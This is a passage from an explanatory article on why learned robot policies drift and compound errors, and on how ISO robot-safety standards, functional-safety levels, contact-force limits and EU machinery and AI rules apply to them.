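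Conventional robots face the same physics, but their engineers keep each contact nearly the same by clamping parts in fixtures and controlling the surroundings. People want learned policies largely for places where this isn't possible. A policy can compensate by tracking the object and correcting its push, if its training covered the situation the contact has produced.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Agia lists distribution shift, compounding error and the open-ended variety of everyday settings among the factors that undermine learned policies after deployment. Training determines the network's output only for observations similar to the demonstrations. For other observations, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

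Two sets of tests from 2025 measured the effect by altering LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tabletop tasks on which many vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* varied the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. In the worst cases, modest changes reduced the success rate from 95% to below 30%. The models were most sensitive to the camera viewpoint and starting pose.

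Rewording the instruction had much less effect, but further tests in *LIBERO-Plus* showed that the models tended to ignore it altogether. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found the same problem. Models kept making their usual grasping motion after the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and their outputs did not change when the instruction was gibberish. Success fell from above 90% to zero under *LIBERO-PRO*'s altered conditions.

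Moving the camera changed the outcome for these models, even though it should make no difference to the task. The models also often failed to change their motion when the instruction changed. A policy that always makes the same motion is repeatable, but it is still unpredictable for a person who tells the robot to leave the knife and take the spoon. These results come from simulation and from models fine-tuned on narrow data in which the camera had hardly moved, so they show how brittle a policy can be, not that every policy is this brittle.

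Someone can also change a policy's behaviour on purpose by altering the images or instructions it receives, as Li, Yin and colleagues describe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

### Why errors grow

Even in a familiar room, a policy can create its own distribution shift. If the robot's hand drifts a centimetre off the demonstrated path, the camera image differs slightly from those in the training data, so the next action is a little less accurate and moves the hand further away. Errors therefore compound in robot control, unlike in tasks such as labelling photographs, where a wrong label doesn't affect the next photograph.

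Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task have $T$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy makes a mistake at a given step, measured in situations from the demonstrations. Each step spent doing the wrong thing costs 1. As long as the policy has made no mistake, it is still in familiar situations, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. After that, nothing is known about its behaviour, and in the worst case all the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps go wrong. Adding this up gives

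$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2 .$$

With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10 bad steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 40. At 1,000 steps, which a robot performing 50 actions a second completes in 20 seconds, the bound equals the total number of steps, so it no longer limits how many can be bad. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of bad steps in this 1,000-step task would be $\varepsilon T$, or one.

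In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineer trains a policy on demonstrations, lets it run, and records the situations it gets into. An expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these examples to the data, trains the policy again and repeats the procedure. Over several rounds, the data come to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

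The error rate $\varepsilon$ now applies to situations the policy visits, so a mistake no longer leads to situations missing from the training data. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most $u$ bad steps, the total number of bad steps is about $u\,\varepsilon\,T$, plus a term that shrinks with more rounds. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate as before, that makes 0.5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 5 in a task of 1,000. But if the robot has knocked a glass off the table, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the total can again grow with $T^2$.

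DAgger is also inconvenient on real hardware, because the expert has to say what they would do while a half-trained policy controls the arm. Letting the expert take over when a failure seems close, as Hu and colleagues did with their shirt-hanging robot, yields similar data and is easier for the expert.

Chi and colleagues suggest that compounding error affects policies less when they output positions instead of velocities. If a velocity command is 1 cm/s too high for ten seconds, the hand ends up 10 cm off, but a position target that is 1 cm off leaves the hand 1 cm off however long the error lasts.

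### When growth is slower, and when it is faster

Ross and Bagnell's bound keeps the error rate $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this assumption can be too pessimistic. If the same network acts at every step, longer demonstrations give it more training examples. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the error rate may fall roughly as $C/(nT)$, where $C$ reflects the complexity of the set of possible policies. Substituting this into the bound $\varepsilon T^2$ gives $CT/n$, which grows only linearly with $T$.

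If the task is scored only as a success or a failure, the error bound can be independent of the rollout's length, because the chance of any mistake in the whole rollout is at most $\varepsilon T$, or about $C/n$. Foster, Block and Misra proved bounds of this kind for training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in general.

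Their argument works well when actions are discrete, as words are, and the policy can match the expert exactly. A robot's joint angles are continuous, so the policy is always slightly off, and its reliability depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor $\rho$ and adds a new error of 0.1 mm. After 50 steps, the deviation is about 1 mm if $\rho = 0.9$, 5 mm if $\rho = 1$, and 116 mm if $\rho = 1.1$. In the last case, the deviation grows exponentially and would in theory reach nearly 14 metres after another 50 steps.

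A policy's errors can compound even when the robot is easy to balance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's data makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

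A simplified example shows how a policy can destabilise a stable robot. Let $x_t$ be the hand's distance from the path and $a_t$ the correction, with $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + a_t$. Without correction, the hand returns to the path. The expert stays exactly on the path and never corrects. A policy that outputs $a_t = 0.2\,x_t$ matches every demonstration, because the demonstrations only include $x_t = 0$. But once something nudges the hand off the path, its distance from the path grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step.

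The theorem does not cover demonstrations that spread widely enough around the path to show the expert's corrections. It also does not cover policies that react abruptly, use earlier observations as well as the current one, or vary their randomness strongly with the situation. Action chunks and diffusion policies have some of these properties, and Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this is one reason these methods succeed.

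Pan and colleagues reached a compatible explanation through experiments. When flow-matching policies had an advantage, it came from computing the action in several steps, each trained separately, with noise added during training. Policies built this way were better at producing plausible actions from unfamiliar observations. A two-step policy with these features, but no randomness at run time, performed about as well as flow matching. Because the useful noise was added during training, a robot can get much of the benefit without moving differently each time.

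## What do robot safety standards require, and of which part of the robot?

Most of the control requirements in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, apply to safety functions, whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. These functions usually run on separate hardware from the program that performs the task. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot on its own, which counts as partly completed machinery. Part 2, sold in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation with its gripper, workpieces and fences. The standard sets no limit on how much a robot's path may vary between runs. The tables of contents of both parts list clauses on stopping, monitoring speed and limiting where the robot can move, but none on repeating the task motion.

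### Risk assessment

ISO 10218 takes its method for assessing risk from ISO 12100, a standard that applies to all kinds of machinery. The engineer first defines what the machine is for, who will be near it and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards. If a robot arm picks up a mug beside a person, its elbow might strike the person's forearm, its gripper might pinch a finger against the table, or hot coffee might land in the person's lap. The engineer then estimates the risk from each hazard and decides whether it is acceptable.

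If a risk isn't acceptable, the engineer reduces it in a fixed order. The engineer first changes the design, for example by using a lighter arm, weaker motors or rounded edges, and then adds guards and safety functions, such as a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches. Warnings and instructions come last, for whatever risk remains. Design changes come first because they still work when a scanner breaks or people ignore signs. After each change the engineer estimates the risks again, because a protective measure can create a new hazard, as when a fence traps someone inside with the robot.

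The assessment applies to one installation. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* examines a single job, fastening collars to an aircraft fuselage, in three set-ups: without collaboration, with fixed sensors, and with a safety zone that changes as the robot works. Part 2 of ISO 10218 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only the application as a whole can be collaborative. An arm that is safe beside a person when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife. The application includes the task program, so if a learned policy replaces that program, retraining the policy arguably changes what the engineer assessed.

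### How dependable a safety function must be

A safety function is a chain of components. A scanner detects a person, a safety controller decides to stop the arm, and a switch cuts the motor power. Two standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, grade the whole chain by its PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people without the protection. A faulty scanner that stops the robot for no reason is only a nuisance. To a good approximation, the contributions add up:

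$$\text{PFH} = \text{PFH}_{\text{sensor}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{logic}} + \text{PFH}_{\text{output}} .$$

If the three parts contribute $2 \times 10^{-7}$, $1 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, the total is $6 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 190 years of continuous operation. ISO 13849-1 sorts the result into performance levels (PL) and IEC 62061 into safety integrity levels (SIL):

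| PFH (per hour) | PL | SIL | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a | none | 1 to 11 years |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The example chain falls in the band for PL d and SIL 2. The PFH mainly reflects random hardware failures, so both standards add requirements for the circuit's structure, fault detection and software development.

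Even at these rates, if 10,000 robots each run 4,000 hours a year and their protective stops only just reach PL d, about 40 of those stops will fail dangerously every year. Someone gets hurt only if the fault goes unnoticed until a person needs the stop.

ISO 13849-1 offers a decision tree for finding the level a function needs. The level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether the person is exposed often or for long, and whether they can avoid the harm. If the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, the function needs PL d if the person can get out of the way and PL e if they practically can't. Predictability can affect whether the person can avoid the harm. A worker who knows a slow arm's usual route can keep clear of it, but if the arm takes a new route each time, the engineer may have to assume that the worker can't and require PL e, which lowers the highest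 permitted PFH by a factor of ten.

A learned policy fails at its task far more often than these rates allow. The policy with 99% success in the earlier example fails six times an hour, which is at least six million times the rate at which a PL d function may fail dangerously. The standards can allow this as long as people's safety doesn't depend on the policy succeeding. Whether a learned component may perform a safety function itself is a separate question.

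### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required all safety-related control functions to meet PL d and to have a Category 3 structure under ISO 13849-1, in which a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition largely abandons this rule. An annex to Part 2 instead lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each its own default level.

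The emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, needs PL c or SIL 1. The protective stop, which a scanner or gate switch triggers, needs PL d or SIL 2, as does the function that keeps the robot at reduced speed (no more than 250 mm/s). Designers can depart from these defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. The standard's table of contents marks the annex as normative, so anyone who claims to comply has to follow it, although IBF Solutions describes it as informative, meaning advisory.

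The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three because engineers treat it as an addition to the automatic protection, never as a replacement for it. It only helps if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

The requirement for Category 3 has loosened too. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, two of the automation company's safety specialists said that a SIL 2 function would not need Category 3 if its PFH was below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$, or one dangerous failure in about 258 years. They wondered whether this would lead to single-channel safety systems in robotics.

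Part 1 now also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only PL b. The manufacturer measures these robots' maximum force in a prescribed test. Class II is for all others, probably the vast majority. A very weak arm could therefore qualify for the lower requirements even if its policy is erratic.

Both parts of the revised ISO 10218 include most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people and robots that share a workspace. It covers speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control, in which a person steers the arm directly. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

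In the European Union, following such a standard is voluntary, but once the standard is on an official list, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list for the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. That list expires on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission is preparing a first list for the regulation, expected before the end of 2026, which should include the vast majority of the current standards.

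### Stopping and restarting

Many safety functions stop the robot, on the assumption that standstill is a safe state, meaning that the machine poses no unacceptable risk. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the controller cuts motor power immediately, and on a typical arm mechanical brakes then bring the joints to rest. In category 1, the motors bring the arm to a stop before the controller cuts the power. In category 2, the motors stop the arm and then hold it in position with the power on.

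An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can also be category 2, which lets the robot resume work quickly but requires another safety function to check that the arm stays still. These stop categories are unrelated to Category 3 of ISO 13849-1.

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. An arm may stop while it is pressing someone's hand against a table, so both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving the arm without drive power. Some robots, such as those on two legs, can fall over when they lose power.

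Restarting a robot that runs a learned policy can also be a problem. Both parts contain requirements for a restart interlock, which prevents the robot from moving again until someone resets it. The person who presses the reset button can know where the robot will move next if it follows a stored path, but a robot with a learned policy may continue by another route, especially if that person's arm is now in the camera image.

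### Robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 applies to industrial workplaces, where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are working adults. Part 2 excludes service robots and consumer products, so it doesn't cover a robot that folds laundry in a home.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. ISO has since worked on a revision for service robots in general. The method is the same as for factory robots, beginning with a risk assessment, but the people nearby may be children or frail, and are usually untrained.

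The 2014 edition also has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. It describes two ways to reduce the risk: making the decisions more reliable or limiting the effect of a wrong one. For a learned policy, the second is generally easier to demonstrate, because an engineer can test a speed limit without knowing every situation the policy will meet.

### How far away must a person be?

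Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot can work at speed while people are far away but has to stop before anyone can touch it in motion. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the required distance from ISO/TS 15066 as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .$$

The first three terms are the distances that the person and the robot cover before the robot is at rest. Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s, the system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 s to stop. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes that they walk straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s the whole time:

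$$S_h = 1.6 \times (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64\ \text{m}.$$

During the reaction time, the robot covers $S_r = 1.0 \times 0.1 = 0.10$ m. Its stopping distance $S_s$ is 0.15 m, which is what an arm needs to brake evenly from 1.0 m/s to zero in 0.3 s. The intrusion distance $C$ allows for a hand that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, here 0.20 m. The last two terms are the errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, together 0.10 m. The required gap is therefore

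$$S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19\ \text{m}.$$

More than half of this gap comes from the person's movement and only 0.25 m from the robot's.

The calculation needs dependable limits on the robot's speed and on how long it takes to stop. Part 1 lists safety functions for these limits, including ones for stopping time and stopping distance, and its Annex H sets out how to measure both. The calculation doesn't require the robot to take the same path each time. $Z_r$ is the error in measuring the robot's current position, not the spread of its positions over many runs.

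### How fast may the robot touch someone?

Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the speed limit from a simple collision model. In this model, a robot with effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$ strikes a stationary body part with effective mass $m_H$, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$.

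The spring is most compressed when robot and body part move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. The kinetic energy lost by then has gone into the spring, and it equals

$$\tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H} .$$

A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

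$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}} .$$

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit applies to quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps the body part against something. If the person can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second, the limit doubles to 280 N.

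*Safe physical HRI* (2019) works through this case for a robot with 23.9 kg of moving mass and no load. The specification's rule of thumb takes half the moving mass plus the load, so $m_R$ is 11.95 kg and $\mu$ is 9.2 kg. With the 280 N limit,

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{9.2 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.58\ \text{m/s}.$$

At that speed, the chest compresses by about 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a small apple dropped one metre.

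*Safe physical HRI* gets 0.50 m/s because it uses the pressure limit of 240 N/cm², over a contact area of 1 cm², instead of the force limit. The robot has to respect both limits, so 0.50 m/s applies if its contact area is that small. Above about 1.2 cm², the force limit is stricter.

The permitted speed is lower if the robot can trap someone. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the 280 N limit to the first half second of such a contact and 140 N afterwards. If the person stands against a wall, the chest can't move away, and $\mu$ rises to the robot's full 11.95 kg. Keeping the force below 140 N throughout then requires a speed of at most 0.26 m/s. The motors could also keep pushing after the impact, so the robot has to limit their force too. Soft covers can allow higher speeds. In one case in the same paper, accounting for the cover's softness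 doubled the calculated limit from 0.16 to 0.32 m/s.

According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), stopping a robot after it detects contact is too slow to reduce the first spike of force by much, so its speed must be low enough before contact. The paper also describes a reduced-speed mode in the draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The spring model makes this doubtful for heavy machines, because it predicts a peak force of about 680 N when an arm with an effective mass of 300 kg pins a chest to a wall at 0.25 m/s.

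The force limits are uncertain. Zanella and colleagues trace them to earlier recommendations and to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. On this account, the limits for impacts are extrapolated. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody has verified them in experiments with people. It has tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device and calculated new limits from the results. *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a new standard for such limits, so the permitted speeds may change.

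### What an unpredictable path costs

Both formulas need a speed, and the first also needs a direction. If the engineer can't say what these will be, the calculation has to use the worst case.

The direction of the robot's motion has only a modest effect on the gap required for speed and separation monitoring. If a stored path only ever moved the arm sideways relative to the person, both robot terms would be zero and the gap would shrink from 1.19 m to 0.94 m. The engineer can't use this 25 cm reduction with a policy that might turn the arm towards the person at any time.

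Not knowing the speed costs more. Suppose the arm can reach 2.0 m/s and nothing prevents the policy from commanding it. With the same braking force, the arm needs 0.6 s and 0.6 m to stop, and the person has more time to approach:

$$S_p = 1.6 \times 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.22\ \text{m}.$$

A safety function that caps the speed at 1.0 m/s brings the gap back to 1.19 m without changing the policy, but it also slows movements that the robot could safely have made faster.

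With power and force limiting, the engineer needs to know which part of the body the robot might hit. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that companies typically set a constant speed based on the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace. For a hand that is free to move, ISO/TS 15066 gives the same force limits as for the chest, but a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of only 0.6 kg. Under the force limit alone, the robot with 23.9 kg of moving mass could therefore hit a hand at up to 1.35 m/s.

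The engineer may be able to justify that speed if a stored path stays low and only hands can get in the way. If a policy might swing the elbow up to chest height, the limit is 0.58 m/s, and a 60 cm reach takes about 1 s instead of 0.45 s. The rule for the head is even stricter, because ISO/TS 15066 permits no contact with it while the robot is moving, as *Safe physical HRI* points out. If a policy could raise the arm to head height, the robot needs a dependable limit on its workspace or some other way to keep the arm away from people's heads.

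Testing also takes more work for a learned policy than for a stored path, where an engineer can measure the contact force at the few places a collision is likely. Under a learned policy, collisions may be likely anywhere the arm can reach, in any posture, so the engineer has to find the worst combination of place and posture or restrict the arm until fewer combinations are possible.

Designers can recover some of the lost speed by measuring where people are. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when the nearest person is far away. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* slows to 0.42 m/s when someone comes within 0.73 m, and keeps working. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting task that took 10% less time when the safety zones grew and shrank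 with the speeds of the robot and the operator. Such methods rely on current measurements of the robot and the person, so they can also work with a learned policy, provided that the safety function uses a sound limit on how far the arm can move before it stops.

Limiting speed or force is not enough when a hazard depends on the task motion itself. For example, a robot pouring boiling water can scald a hand at any speed without touching it. The engineer would normally first try to change the design, perhaps by using a lidded cup or cooler water, and then look for a safety function that can keep the spout away from people. If neither works, the person's safety depends on the policy pouring in the right place, so the policy is performing a safety function.

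## May a learned component be responsible for safety?

Engineers can make a learned component responsible for safety on purpose, for example by using a neural network to detect people and stop the arm. It can also become responsible by default when nothing else protects people from its mistakes, as with the policy that pours boiling water. International standards offer no settled method for either case. European law allows learned safety functions but generally requires an independent body to assess them.

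### What a trained network lacks

Functional safety engineering makes sure safety functions work when needed. It distinguishes random failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which come from a design mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers rely on a strict development process to guard against systematic failures, which the PFH largely leaves out. They write a complete specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and analyse how each part can fail.

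For a laser scanner, one requirement might be to cut the motor power if any beam measures less than 1.19 m in two successive scans. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this, and a tester can test it by placing an object at 1.18 m and then at 1.20 m. Engineers can list the ways the hardware can fail, such as a dirty window or a welded contact.

Nobody can write such a requirement for a network that finds people in camera images, because a person can't be defined in terms of pixels. The training images take the place of the specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, describes the problems this causes. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition under the same title in 2024.

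Without individual requirements, an engineer has no requirement to trace a particular behaviour back to. Engineers can usually test each protective measure in conventional software on its own, but measures in a learned component aren't separable. If engineers add night-time images because the network misses people in the dark, the retraining may also change how it handles people in the rain. Coverage tests, which check that testing has run every branch of conventional code, lose much of their value too, because a single image runs every line in many networks.

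These problems remain even if the network is deterministic. TR 5469 notes that many AI models are deterministic but seem probabilistic because their surroundings vary too much for anyone to check every case.

One example in TR 5469 is a model that uses a distance sensor to determine how close an operator may safely come. If someone later speeds up the machine, the model's outputs become wrong even though its inputs look the same. In the earlier separation example, doubling the arm's speed raised the required gap from 1.19 to 2.22 m, but a model trained at the lower speed would still classify 1.19 m as safe.

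### IEC 61508 and TR 5469

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard behind many industry-specific ones, including IEC 62061. The software part of its 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults while a system runs. It makes no recommendation about this technique at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4. This entry doesn't address a trained network that detects people, although it is sometimes cited as a ban on AI.

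A third edition of IEC 61508 has been in development for several years. NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware for robots, reports that it leads the expert group for the standard. Companies often take such roles, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in how the standard treats AI.

TR 5469 offers a provisional way to sort uses of AI. It gives information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. Its usage levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function:

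| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making such decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in a scanner |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the logic for a stop |
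| B2 | Helps with development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy changes how often the stop has to act |
| D | Stays outside and can't affect it, because of sufficient separation | A policy runs on an isolated computer |

The technology classes describe what an engineer can demonstrate about the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not, but additional design and testing methods can make up for what they lack. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A single network can span several classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, the software libraries that run it can be Class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

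TR 5469 allows for a network that stops the arm (level A1), provided the network belongs to Class I or II. It identifies no adequate methods for Class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes. Learning during use is possible only at level D, so at the other levels a network's weights must stay fixed after development.

A large vision-language-action model is probably Class III today, so it matters whether it counts as level C or D. Running it on a separate computer isn't enough to establish which level applies, because the policy still determines how often the arm moves toward a person and the protective stop has to act.

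Suppose the stop has the PFH of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ from the earlier example, the robot runs 4,000 hours a year, and a yearly test finds any hidden fault. On average, the stop is out of order for $6 \times 10^{-7} \times 4{,}000 / 2$, or 0.12%, of the time. If the policy endangers someone once in ten years, about 0.00012 injuries a year result. If it endangers someone every hour, someone is injured within an hour of the stop failing, and the rate rises to about 0.0024 injuries a year, twenty times as many.

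An engineer can remove this dependence by assuming the worse case. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 do roughly this, since they limit dangerous failures per hour, a measure meant for functions in frequent demand. This makes the argument for level D much stronger, but the argument covers only hazards that the stop can prevent.

### The successor document, and road vehicles

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is for the requirements, Part 2 is for guidance, and Part 3 is for examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 has nearly the same scope as TR 5469, including AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Voting and comments on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional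 safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change and normally needs at least one more ballot before publication.

Carmakers faced the question sooner, because an automated car can't avoid every danger by stopping. At motorway speed, braking for a plastic bag can cause a crash, so the car must recognise what is in front of it. ISO 21448 therefore covers harm that arises without any fault, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road vehicle standards to AI components. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, justify their choice of data, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

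UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also based on such an argument, called a safety case. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or a minimum level of performance on the road. Developers have to state why the product is safe enough, support each claim with evidence, and keep checking the claims while the product is in use. This approach allows neural networks, but it relies on assessors to notice hazards that the developer overlooked. Most robot arms can avoid that difficulty because they can usually stop safely, unlike a car on a motorway.

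### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that a third party must assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ..." and machinery with embedded systems that have such behaviour.

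Under the regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure against a risk. A network that detects people and stops the arm clearly qualifies, but a policy that folds laundry does not, even if it behaves erratically. A policy that pours boiling water is harder to classify, because people's safety depends on it but nobody designed the pouring as a protective measure. The rule may therefore miss components that became responsible for safety without being designed for that role.

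The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. Taken literally, the term covers networks that keep changing during use, but not the fixed-weight networks in many products. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, expects the term to cover much more than many technologists assume. TR 5469 gives some indirect support for a broad reading, because it allows learning during use only outside safety functions. A literal reading would therefore require third-party assessment for components that TR 5469 gives no way to justify, while exempting the fixed-weight networks that manufacturers are more likely to use. Only the authorities and courts can settle which reading applies.

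Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III applies to the policy itself. It covers control systems for machinery that has self-evolving behaviour or logic and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a control system must not cause the machinery to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must allow people to correct the machinery at all times.

This wording lets the robot take a different path in every run, provided it stays inside the space. An engineer can describe the space with coordinates and have a separate controller enforce it. The "defined task" is harder to enforce when a robot accepts any instruction in words. If its task is to tidy a kitchen, putting a pan on a hot stove might be part of the task or a dangerous departure from it, and a spatial boundary can't distinguish the two.

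The regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, where many learned policies run today. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and these may include some home robots.

Retraining a policy after the sale can count as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. If a retrained arm swings closer to people but the existing fence still suffices, the change probably does not meet the legal threshold, though an engineer should repeat the risk assessment.

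### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that are part of regulated products. Its Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. The act's requirements apply directly to AI systems in products covered by Section A, while for products covered by Section B they must be introduced through the product law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

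The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which amend a law without a full legislative procedure. The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply on that date to AI in products that remain in Section A, and on 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses.

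The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027, as the testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. Manufacturers may therefore need a third-party assessment for a learned safety function up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply with these requirements.

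The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The preamble excludes systems used solely for automation, convenience or better performance, and most learned policies are used this way. But the definition also includes components whose failure or malfunction endangers people, so it seems to cover a policy that can drive a heavy arm into someone. The manufacturer has a stronger case that the policy is not a safety component if separate safety functions make its malfunctions harmless.

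According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the change means that manufacturers in principle don't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards, and its failure can kill or seriously injure workers. The omnibus does require the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether workers end up less safe depends mostly on the wording of the delegated acts.

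### Keeping AI out of the safety function

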